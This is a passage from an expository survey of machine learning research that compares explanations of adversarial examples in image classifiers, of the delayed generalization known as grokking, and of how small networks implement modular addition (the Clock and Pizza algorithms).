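The number of classes increases from left to right in each row, and having more classes might make the task more fragile for other reasons. But the network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while the one with 6 classes in 2 dimensions kept only 31.0%, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation. Width has a separate effect, because at two or more classes per dimension the wider network was always more robust. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to those of the other classes.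 Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the superposition account predicts.

Together these experiments are good evidence that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, since the toy network contains little else that could. They also support Tanay and Griffin's conclusion that linearity alone is not enough, because the network was just as linear when no attack succeeded.

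Toy networks can't show that superposition is necessary for adversarial examples, and Stevinson and colleagues didn't claim that it is. Tanay and Griffin's overfitted linear classifier is a counterexample, because tiny changes to its inputs caused it to misclassify them even though it had no hidden layer in which features could be superposed.

### Opening the bottleneck in a vision transformer

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to patches of an image. Just before the final layer, they inserted a bottleneck with between 2 and 10 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

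For each successful attack, they compared two measures for every class except the source and the target. The first was the class's overlap with the attack direction, w_c · (w_t − w_s). The second used the gradient of the class's logit to estimate how far the perturbation pushed the image towards that class. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the overlaps predicted. The average correlation between the two measures was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and fell steadily to 0.16 with 10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34.

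The account predicts this decline, because class directions with more room overlap less and have less influence on the attack. It would also predict fewer successful attacks, at least if the overlaps between classes were the main weakness. That didn't happen:

| | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 57.6% | 89.1% |
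| Accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images | 50.2% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy under attack, ε = 2/255 | 11.5% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues used the last three rows to argue that vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity. A network that lacked capacity should do worse on both corrupted and attacked images, but only accuracy on corrupted images rose with the width of the bottleneck. The same figures are a problem for their own account, because widening the bottleneck removed most of the overlap between classes but made the network no harder to attack. The attack defeated about 80% of the images that the narrow network had classified correctly, and about 85% of those the wide network had.

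A defender of the superposition explanation can answer that the wide network still has overlapping features in its earlier layers, which the bottleneck doesn't affect. That may well be true, but the explanation then depends on features that nobody has identified. To test it, researchers would need to reduce the overlaps throughout a real classifier without changing its capacity or training data, and then attack it. Gorton and Lewis knew of no way to control superposition in real networks.

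Overlaps can also become important without an artificial bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with increasing weight decay and estimated how many dimensions their activations effectively used. That number fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The correlation was only 0.14 in the network that most resembled an ordinary classifier, which they trained with a weight decay of 0.1, as in their other image experiments.

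### Three explanations of transfer

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might explain why attacks transfer between networks, if correlations in the data determine how a network arranges its features. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training their toy classifier on three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent, so networks with different random starts could arrange their class directions in almost any way, and only 5% of attacks transferred. In the second, classes came in pairs that tended to be active together, and 33% transferred. In the third, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together. The networks learned nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% of attacks transferred.

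Attacks can transfer without a shared arrangement, however. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, considered two networks that compute the same function from differently arranged representations. Any attack on the input works equally well on both, because they give the same output for every input. In the toy classifier, the overlaps largely determine the function, so making two networks' overlaps more alike also makes their functions more alike. We therefore can't tell from the rise from 5% to 98% whether the similarity in overlaps or the similarity in function matters.

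Gupta and colleagues also trained ten ResNet18 classifiers from different random starts. Attacks on the images transferred between them, but perturbations added directly to a hidden layer mostly did not. The second result is not evidence against shared overlaps. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps are identical, but a perturbation computed for one network's hidden layer points the wrong way in the other's.

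The three main explanations of transfer each start from something that separately trained networks have in common:

| Explanation | What the networks share | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Similar weights, so the same direction is harmful | A linear classifier often repeated a deep network's mistakes (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Why training leads to similar weights |
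| Non-robust features | Fragile patterns that predict the label | Architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were easier to fool (Ilyas and colleagues) | Why attacks transfer poorly between networks trained on the same images by different methods |
| Superposition | Similar overlaps, shaped by correlations in the data | Transfer rose as the arrangements converged (Stevinson and colleagues) | Whether the same happens in ordinary image classifiers |

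No observation so far clearly favours one of the explanations. Nakkiran's attacks, which fooled one network and hardly any others, rule out only the claim that every attack exploits something networks share. Each explanation is compatible with some weights, features or overlaps being peculiar to one network.

The toy classifier with independent inputs comes closest to separating the accounts. Attacks rarely transferred between its networks, even though all were linear and solved the same task, so linearity and a common task are not enough for transfer. This doesn't rule out the account of Goodfellow and colleagues, who also assumed that the networks learn similar weights, which these did not. The result is also consistent with the non-robust features account. When the inputs are independent, a little evidence for an unrelated class doesn't help predict the target, so an attack that adds it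 exploits a quirk of one network. If classes are often active together, evidence for one may help predict another, and a perturbation that uses it could count as a non-robust feature. On that reading, both accounts predict that transfer increases with the correlations.

A better test would use networks that rely on the same features of the images but arrange them differently. Attacks should transfer poorly between such networks if transfer depends on shared overlaps between classes, but should still transfer if shared features are enough. Stevinson and colleagues found a possible starting point when they adapted a vision transformer, already trained on millions of other images, to CIFAR-10. Accuracy was close to 100%, and the class directions were about equally spaced but in a different order in each run. The test would need networks that were pretrained separately, because starting from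 the same pretrained weights could by itself make attacks transfer.

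## Predictions, counterexamples and interventions: what causes the delay in grokking?

Grokking is easier to experiment on than adversarial examples. A small network shows the whole effect within minutes, so researchers can change one part of the training at a time and see how that affects the delay.

In the paper that named grokking, Power and colleagues found that the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In one task, the network had to compose permutations of five objects. When the training set contained 25% to 30% of all the equations, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. At that rate, a network trained on 25% of the equations takes 5 to 8 times as long to generalize as one trained on 30%. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

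Power and colleagues also compared training methods, and weight decay helped most. Networks trained with it needed less than half as much data to generalize as those trained with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights towards their random starting values instead of towards zero helped slightly less. They concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Given enough data, some networks generalized without weight decay or added noise.

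### The weight-norm account

Liu and colleagues explained the delay by plotting a network's training and test loss against its weight norm. The training loss typically forms an L, high when the weights are too small to fit the data and near zero at all larger norms. The test loss forms a U, low only at intermediate norms. On the flat part of the L, the training loss has almost no gradient, so a network with large weights moves towards the bottom of the U only slowly, through weight decay. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

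The picture also implies a formula. In plain gradient descent, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. If nothing else changes the norm, the time it takes to fall from N₁, its value when the network has memorized, to N₂, its value when the network generalizes, is

T ≈ ln(N₁/N₂) / (ηλ)

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, May 2026) adapted this formula to AdamW, a common optimizer that adjusts each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients. Under AdamW the norm fell about four times more slowly than the formula implies, so the paper added a correction factor. Its main example was a transformer that learned addition modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The transformer's norm was about 109 when it had memorized and about 50 when it generalized. The formula gives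 a delay of 780 steps, or 3,100 after the correction.

They fitted the correction to that setting and then predicted the delay in 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The delays varied 41-fold, and the predictions were off by 17.7% on average, about as much as runs with identical settings differ from each other.

This accuracy is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the norm causes the delay. The ratio N₁/N₂ varied little for a given architecture, so most of the accuracy comes from the factor 1/(ηλ). Any process that weight decay drives at a speed proportional to ηλ would fit about as well.

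### How circuit efficiency predicted ungrokking

Varma and colleagues offered a reason why a network's norm should fall as it generalizes. Larger logits lower the cross-entropy loss but usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. The network best balances the two by relying on the more efficient circuit, the one that produces larger logits from the same norm, which is usually the generalizing circuit.

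Their model has two lookup tables, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. When the generalizing table needed more norm than the memorizing one, the test loss never fell. When gradient descent strengthened both tables equally fast, the test loss fell at the same time as the training loss. In this model, grokking therefore requires the generalizing circuit to be more efficient, meaning that it needs less norm, and to be learned more slowly.

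The predictions follow from how efficiency changes with the amount of training data. Adding a training example can't, on average, make the trained network more efficient, because a more efficient network would also have been the better solution for the smaller dataset. A generalizing circuit already predicts the new example, so its efficiency stays the same, but a memorizing circuit has to change for nearly every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows.

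Suppose memorizing needs one unit of weight per training example, while the generalizing circuit needs 1,000 units however many examples there are. With 3,000 examples, generalizing needs a third as much weight as memorizing, so weight decay gradually favours it. Memorizing needs less weight if there are only 300 examples. The two need the same amount at 1,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

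They therefore expected a grokked network to return to memorizing when its dataset shrinks, in this case from 3,000 examples to 300, and called this effect ungrokking. Neural networks often forget an old task when they train on a new one, but this prediction is more specific. The network should forget even though it sees nothing new. Its final test accuracy should drop sharply once the reduced dataset is smaller than the critical size. Weight decay strength should not affect how much it forgets, because the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient.

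They also predicted that a network trained on a dataset close to the critical size might end up with one circuit, or with a mixture of both and mediocre test accuracy, which they called semi-grokking. Their experiments confirmed both ungrokking and semi-grokking, and in one semi-grokking run test accuracy rose late and stopped at 83%. Ungrokking was the riskier prediction, because the theory allowed two outcomes near the critical size and would not have been refuted if semi-grokking had never appeared.

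### Did the rival accounts predict anything else?

Defenders of circuit efficiency argue that most of its rivals predict nothing about these experiments, and that some predict the wrong outcome. One rival attributes the delay to the difficulty of learning a good representation of the inputs. If so, a network that has already learned one should keep it when the dataset shrinks. Another describes training as a random walk among solutions that fit the data. If the walk stops at a generalizing solution, ungrokking can't happen. If it doesn't stop, a network should sometimes ungrok even when its dataset stays the same.

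The comparison is fair to these two but less fair to the weight-norm account, because one side chose the experiments, and a theory that makes no prediction about an experiment hasn't failed it. Liu and colleagues claimed that their two curves explain how grokking depends on the amount of data, so they might have been able to derive a prediction about a shrinking dataset if asked.

A simpler theory also predicts ungrokking. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) summarizes an analysis by Boursier and colleagues (2025), in which a network first fits the training data and weight decay then slowly moves it towards the smallest weights that still fit. Those weights generalize when there is plenty of data, but may well memorize when there is very little. As long as weight decay is weak, its strength changes how fast the network reaches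 those weights but not which weights it reaches.

This theory makes much the same predictions without relying on the idea of circuits. Ungrokking is therefore good evidence that weight decay keeps selecting among solutions after the network has fitted its training data, but it isn't good evidence that the network contains two separate circuits.

### Grokking without weight decay, without a falling norm and without a neural network

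The weight-norm and circuit-efficiency accounts both rely on weight decay, yet the best-known run by Power and colleagues used none. Kumar and colleagues, who proposed the lazy-to-rich account, also produced grokking in a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent without weight decay. According to Leon's summary, the delay appeared when the network's initial features suited the task badly and there was an intermediate amount of data. With too little data, the network never learned useful features, and with more, it improved on the test set as it fit the training set. Leon concludes that grokking doesn't require the weight norm to fall.

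Larger tasks provide similar cases. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) cites Golechha's 2024 study of networks trained on MNIST digits and IMDb film reviews. Some of these networks grokked without weight decay while their weight norm was rising, and Golechha concluded that the norm is only correlated with grokking.

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other penalties on the weights. They used the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values and favours weights of exactly zero, and the nuclear norm, which favours weight matrices of low rank. Networks trained with either penalty grokked on addition modulo 97, much as they do with weight decay. With the ℓ1 penalty, the networks generalized even though the Euclidean norm of their weights rose.

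They also proved a general result about such delays. At first the gradient of the training loss is much larger than that of a weak penalty, so the network fits the data. Once the loss is small, the penalty causes most of the change in the weights, but each step moves them only in proportion to the learning rate times the penalty's strength. Halving either the learning rate or the strength therefore doubles the delay. The formula from the May study was so accurate because it has this same dependence, which holds for many penalties besides weight decay.

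The second phase leads to generalization only if the penalty favours solutions that generalize. In one task, a linear model had to recover a list of mostly zeros from a limited number of measurements. Weight decay alone caused a sudden late change in the test error, but the model didn't generalize. It did generalize with the ℓ1 penalty. Weight decay is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking.

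Other researchers found grokking in models that aren't neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict the output for a new input from its similarity to known inputs. According to Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Mallinar and colleagues found it in recursive feature machines, which learn features but have no neurons and don't use backpropagation, the usual way of computing a network's gradients.

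The cause of the delay is easiest to see in linear regression with weight decay, for which Leon describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2026). If a model has more parameters than training examples, part of its weight vector has no effect on the training predictions. Gradient descent quickly fits the rest. The unused part starts at random values that make predictions for new examples less accurate, and only weight decay shrinks it. If ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient, is 0.0001, the unused part takes about 46,000 steps to shrink to 1% of its starting size.

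Late improvement on test data requires neither feature learning nor competing circuits, because it also occurs in linear models, which have neither. One can reasonably object that this is a different phenomenon from a transformer suddenly learning modular addition, but then the answer depends on how one defines grokking.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) re-examined an MNIST example from Liu and colleagues, who had trained a network on only 1,000 images and multiplied its initial weights by more than four. At several points in training, Chou and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier to the network's last hidden layer. The classifier's accuracy fell in the period before the network's test accuracy improved, which means that the network's representation was getting worse. They concluded that the late improvement was an artefact of the final layer and not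 genuine grokking.

When they removed both unusual settings, the delay disappeared. They also pointed out that the network reached only about 80% test accuracy, compared with almost 98% for a support vector machine, although the support vector machine's figure is typical of training on all 60,000 images. Their result is consistent with the claim that large initial weights caused the delay in this example, but it suggests that such a delay can differ in kind from the one in modular arithmetic.

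### Rounding errors and growing logits

Without weight decay, a network trained with cross-entropy on a small training set usually memorizes the data and never generalizes. Prieto and colleagues found that the computer's arithmetic often causes this failure.

To calculate the softmax, a computer adds the exponentials of all the logits. In the common 32-bit format, once the correct logit exceeds a wrong class's logit by about 17, adding the wrong class's exponential no longer changes the sum. If this happens for every wrong class, the computed loss and the gradient for the correct class are both exactly zero.

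Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and counted how many training examples had reached this state. With enough data, the networks began to generalize, then stopped as these errors spread. They stopped earliest with 16-bit numbers, later with 32-bit numbers and latest with 64-bit numbers. With the smallest training set, they stopped before test accuracy had improved. Deliberately setting the correct class's gradient to zero halted generalization similarly.

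They then repaired the softmax by replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

A logit of 17 then counts as 18 instead of 24 million, so the smaller terms are not lost to rounding when they are added. With this change, networks grokked on three common tasks without any regularization, while their weight norm rose substantially. This is strong evidence that rounding errors had prevented grokking, because the change does not affect the data or the architecture. It also shows that grokking does not require the weight norm to fall.

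The repaired networks still generalized late, so rounding errors don't cause the delay itself. Prieto and colleagues attributed that to the growth of the logits. After a network had fitted its training data, they found, its updates pointed largely in the direction that enlarges the existing weights. They therefore removed that part of the gradient g:

g⊥ = g − [(θ · g)/(θ · θ)] θ

Here θ is the vector of all weights. A transformer trained with plain gradient descent on g⊥ reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting.

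This second experiment doesn't separate the effect of growing logits from that of a growing norm. A step at right angles to the weights changes their length very little, so the method also keeps the norm almost constant, and the result fits Liu and colleagues' explanation too. With squared error, enlarging the outputs doesn't keep lowering the loss, because the outputs overshoot their targets. Prieto and colleagues used this to explain why shallow networks trained with squared error can grok without weight decay. But those networks still show a delay, which needs a cause other than growing logits.

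Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay by changing only the input. They represented each number by a random string of 14 bits instead of giving it its own input position. Memorizing became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together. Miller and colleagues did roughly the opposite, inducing grokking on arithmetic tasks by adding input dimensions with spurious information. The delay evidently depends on how easily a model can memorize, not just on the rule it has to learn.

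### Holding the norm in place

Most of these experiments let the norm change freely, but the June study by Truong and colleagues controlled it. They first trained small two-layer networks on addition modulo 59 and recorded the norm at the moment of grokking. It was about 55 and varied by only 1% to 2% when they changed the share of the data used for training. They then retrained the networks from the same starting weights. After each network had memorized the training data, they rescaled all its weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of its usual value at grokking.

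| ρ | Norm | Median steps to grok, learning rate 0.001 | Median steps to grok, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm, so none of these norms is a threshold they have to cross. But the time they took grew roughly as e^(7.5ρ), so a norm 10% higher than usual about doubled the delay. The growth slowed at ρ = 1.30. The exponent was nearly the same for four task sizes, from modulo 41 to modulo 71.

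Two controls make the result more convincing. Rescaling at every step to the usual norm caused no delay, so the delay does not come from the act of rescaling itself. A single rescaling to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the usual norm changed the grokking time by only about 15%, because the network soon returned to its normal trajectory.

The table also counts against another proposal. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* attributes the transition to the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. This ratio is about six times as high with a norm of 62.8 and a learning rate of 0.008 as with a norm of 46.4 and a learning rate of 0.001. Yet the first combination took more than five times as long to grok.

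Their claim that weight decay can't produce the slow states with a norm of 63 or more conflicts with their own measurements. They tested it only with a decay strength of 1 or higher, but they report elsewhere that networks trained with a strength of 0.3 grok at a norm of about 63. The conflict doesn't affect the delays in the table.

The norm also probably does not matter in itself. This network has three weight matrices, and each layer's output is nearly proportional to its weights, so multiplying all the weights by 1.15 multiplies the logits by about 1.15³, or 1.5. Holding the norm 15% higher is therefore roughly equivalent to keeping the usual norm, multiplying the output by 1.5 and lowering the learning rate by 13%. Since even an eightfold change in the learning rate had a modest effect, most of the delay probably comes from the larger output.

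Kumar and colleagues vary this same scale to make a network lazier, and Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to its growth. The experiment therefore supports their accounts about as well as it supports the weight-norm account.

Results with layer normalization fit this interpretation. Layer normalization rescales a network's activations to a standard size, so the weights before it no longer determine the size of the output. In a small transformer with layer normalization, the total norm at which grokking occurred varied with the settings, and holding any one group of weights at a higher norm at most doubled the delay. Without layer normalization, the exponential pattern returned with an exponent of about 15, so a 10% higher norm made the delay almost five times as long. Truong and colleagues concluded that the norm controls the timing only where it sets the scale of the network's function.

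### When a delay looks like prevention

A month earlier, the May study by Truong and colleagues had seemed to show that a high norm prevents grokking altogether. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 and intervened once it had memorized the training data. All three runs without an intervention grokked. In three other runs they froze the norm at its value after memorization, and in another three they switched off weight decay. None of these six runs grokked within 30,000 steps, and the researchers concluded that grokking requires the norm to shrink.

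The June experiments show why judging runs after a fixed number of steps can mislead. At ρ = 1.30 and a learning rate of 0.001, no run had grokked by step 20,000, and the same group had concluded in an earlier report that grokking was prevented. Most of the runs grokked by step 30,000. In the transformer without layer normalization, runs at ρ = 1.15 seemed stuck after 30,000 steps but grokked at about 74,000.

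The May study froze the norm at about 109, more than twice its value of 50 at grokking. If the delay kept growing exponentially up to that norm, it would be thousands of times longer than usual. This extrapolation is too unreliable to use as an estimate, because the delay grows more slowly at high norms and the study's transformer had layer normalization. But it shows that 30,000 steps are too few to tell whether freezing the norm prevents grokking or only delays it for a very long time.

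Some evidence, however, suggests that the frozen runs were stuck. The direction of their weights had turned by only about 12 degrees since memorization and then levelled off, whereas grokking networks had turned by about 47 degrees. Very slow turning could look the same, though. Rounding errors in the softmax could also have stopped the runs that had no weight decay.

The two studies share three researchers, so they are not independent. Both are also small. The May conclusion about necessity rests on six runs, and the June study used 12 to 16 runs per setting on networks with one or two layers. The June results carried over only partly to sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of a few hidden bits are 1. The exponential pattern is well measured in a few small networks that add numbers, but these studies don't establish that it holds elsewhere.

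### Do features really change late?

On the lazy-to-rich account, a network starts to learn features only when it stops being lazy. If so, its internal representation should hardly change before test accuracy rises, which researchers can check directly.

Chou and colleagues tested this with a measure they call critical dimension, which is lower when a representation is better organized. To compute it, they projected the last hidden layer's activations onto random directions and found the smallest number of directions at which flat boundaries could still separate the classes at least half of the time.

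They measured it in networks that learned modular addition, permutations and sparse parity. It fell gradually throughout training. On test data, 5% to 50% of the total fall happened before test accuracy began to rise. On training data, the share was 20% to 80%. The test figure is more relevant because a network that is memorizing also gets better at separating its training examples.

This refutes a strict version of the account, in which features stay fixed until a sudden switch. Kumar and colleagues treat laziness as a matter of degree, which allows a network to learn features slowly from the start. Chou and colleagues present their result as a refinement of the account. In their version, the final layer adapts to the training data faster than the layers below it can build a representation that generalizes.

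Sager and colleagues tested the role of another change that accompanies grokking, the concentration of computation in fewer neurons. In their standard network, a measure of how evenly a layer's 256 neurons contribute fell from 0.997 when the network had fitted its training data to about 0.6 when it generalized. They then rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of equal size. The networks still grokked, but the computation was spread over the equivalent of 254 neurons instead of 154. The concentration is therefore a by-product of the usual training method, not a cause of generalization.

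### Where each account holds

No account explains every case that researchers call grokking, but each has conditions under which the evidence supports it:

| Account | Evidence against it as a universal explanation | Where the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm (Liu and colleagues) | Networks grok while their norm rises, and at any norm tested in the June study | Networks with weight decay whose norm sets the scale of their output |
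| Circuit efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | Networks grok without weight decay, and linear models have no competing circuits | Networks trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, including how they respond to a smaller dataset |
| Lazy to rich (Kumar and colleagues) | Linear models grok without learning features | Networks whose initial features suit the task badly |
| Growing logits and rounding errors (Prieto and colleagues) | Networks trained with squared error also show a delay | Networks trained with cross-entropy, especially without weight decay |

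These counterexamples most weaken the explanation from Liu and colleagues, who identified the mismatch between the two loss curves as *the* cause of grokking. Varma and colleagues' explanation is the least affected, because they claimed only that their conditions are sufficient.

Some of the accounts probably describe one process at different levels. In a network without layer normalization, larger weights produce larger outputs, which push the network toward lazy training. Changing one of these usually changes the others, which is why the same experiments keep supporting several accounts. The circuit efficiency account is about which solution weight decay favours in the end, so it could be right whichever of the others is right about how fast the network gets there. Leon also suspects that the accounts differ more in level than in substance, and notes that nobody has yet unified them.

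All of them, even the linear models, match a looser description, in which a model quickly fits its training data while a slower process, with little effect on the training loss, makes it generalize. But this description doesn't identify the slow process, so it can't predict that a network will ungrok, or that a repaired softmax will let it generalize. The researchers who made those discoveries had committed to a narrower account.

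## Reading the algorithm from the weights: modular addition and group multiplication

A network that has grokked gets every answer right, so it must contain a working method. Grokking experiments use networks small enough for researchers to inspect every weight and run every possible input. Researchers have still disagreed about how these networks add numbers and how they combine permutations.

### Adding on a circle

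Nanda and colleagues worked out how their transformer adds modulo 113. Researchers now call the method the Clock, because it resembles the way people add hours. Each hour on a clock face is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The angles add to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 gives 2.

The network stores points instead of angles. It gives each number a the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, and it adds two angles by multiplying coordinates:

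cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine. The logit for each possible answer c is then cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. The network does this on several circles, each with a different frequency, or spacing between neighbours. It then adds up the cosines, which all peak at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere, so the correct answer stands out.

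Nanda and colleagues found that their network's input weights used only six of 56 possible frequencies, and that later layers used five of those. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the real logits with this sum lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the logits that the Clock leaves out did not improve the predictions. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

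Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then changed one component, fixing the attention so that it always mixed the two numbers in the same way. This made it hard for the network to multiply their coordinates. The network still learned to add, this time modulo 59, and still placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues proposed that it averages the two points, a method they called the Pizza.

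On the clock face, the midpoint between 8 and 6 is at 210 degrees, 87% of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is on the edge at 30 degrees. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre, as do the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 2 on the clock. Each answer has its own line, and the network must determine which line the midpoint is on, like working out which slice of a pizza an olive is on.

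Doubling the direction gives the answer, since twice 30 degrees is 60 and twice 210 is 420, which is the same direction as 60. A network can double an angle without multiplying because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The Pizza's logit includes this effect as an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre:

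|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. Numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another, so using several circles mostly solves the problem.

### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues derived two measurements from these differences. The first compares how a logit responds to a small shift in each of the two input points. The Pizza uses only the average of the points, so the same shift in either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of shifting one point depends on where the other is. The second measurement, distance irrelevance, divides the spread of the correct logits among pairs that are equally far apart by the spread among all pairs. The Pizza should score low because distance accounts for much of the variation in its logits.

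| Measurement | Learned attention ("Clock") | Constant attention ("Pizza") |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the responses to the two inputs | 33.4% | 99.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 100% | 91.4% |

When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. As they gradually changed the attention from constant to learned, networks switched from Pizza-like to Clock-like scores, and wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to switch. Some networks seemed to use both methods, on different circles. Only about a third of the single-layer transformers that learned the task placed the numbers on circles.

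Zhong and colleagues concluded that even a simple task can have surprisingly diverse solutions. The measurements show that the two networks behave differently, but they are less direct evidence of how each network computes its answer, because a network could score like a Clock without multiplying the coordinates as the Clock does.

### One template for both methods

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The paper modelled this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

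Suppose a network adds modulo 66 and one of its neurons follows a cosine wave that repeats 11 times over the 66 numbers. The neuron then takes the same value on all numbers that leave the same remainder after division by 6. Each such set of equivalent numbers is called a coset. If the modulus is 67, which is prime, no such cosets exist, and the wave is strongest on numbers that are almost equivalent, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and only the correct answer fits all the frequencies.

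They also proved that this requires few frequencies. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that five randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of separating the correct logit from every other by a tenth of its maximum value. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

This account unifies the two methods by describing them less precisely. McCracken and colleagues allowed that Clocks and Pizzas might be different implementations of their algorithm, just as programmers can implement a standard search procedure in different ways. Their account is therefore compatible with everything Zhong and colleagues measured.

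McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to use exact cosets, but widened the idea after finding many frequencies that do not divide the modulus. The wider version is also hard to refute, because almost any network built from a few waves fits it. Their best evidence is that, with a modulus of 66, networks favoured the frequencies that give exact cosets, which the wider version doesn't guarantee.

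### The same disc in both networks

Seven months later, many of the same researchers argued for the stronger claim that the two kinds of network compute their answers in the same way and that the Clock does not arise in ordinary training (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*).

They started from a finding by McCracken and colleagues about the layer after attention. Before the ReLU, most neurons in that layer have a value close to

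cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are shifts that differ from neuron to neuron. If the two shifts in each neuron are equal, a standard identity turns this into

(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

All neurons with the same frequency then depend on only two quantities, the ones in brackets. These are the coordinates of the sum of the two points, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. They fill a disc when plotted for every pair of inputs. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons depend on four quantities and the plot is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The Clock would put the plotted points on a circle, which neurons of this form cannot do.

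Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one Clock model and one Pizza model published by Zhong and colleagues. They grouped neurons by frequency, rather than examining them one at a time, and looked for the directions in which each group's values varied most. In both models, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the values formed the same disc. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without attention, needed four directions and gave a torus, so the method can detect a different shape.

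They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. A neuron with equal shifts responds most when a and b are equal, and in both attention designs, most neurons peaked where a and b were equal or nearly equal. On a scale where 0 means identical, the two attention designs differed by about 0.03, and each differed from the side-by-side network by 0.17 to 0.20.

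*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an explanation by Yip and colleagues of how a disc leads to the right answer. Neurons with the same frequency have many different shifts, so adding up their outputs approximates an integral over all shifts. This integral is proportional to the Pizza's logit formula, including the factor that weakens the signal from opposite numbers. The explanation may also account for the products of sines and cosines that Nanda and colleagues found in their neurons, since a ReLU can create such products from a sum of waves.

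The case against the Clock is strong for the first stage of the computation, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' appendix shows that the two designs are not interchangeable. When they repeated the measurements of Zhong and colleagues on many networks, the designs differed by only 0.21 in distance irrelevance but by 0.78 in how similarly they respond to the two inputs. They label the larger gap a "very strong difference" in their table, although they call the designs very close in the text.

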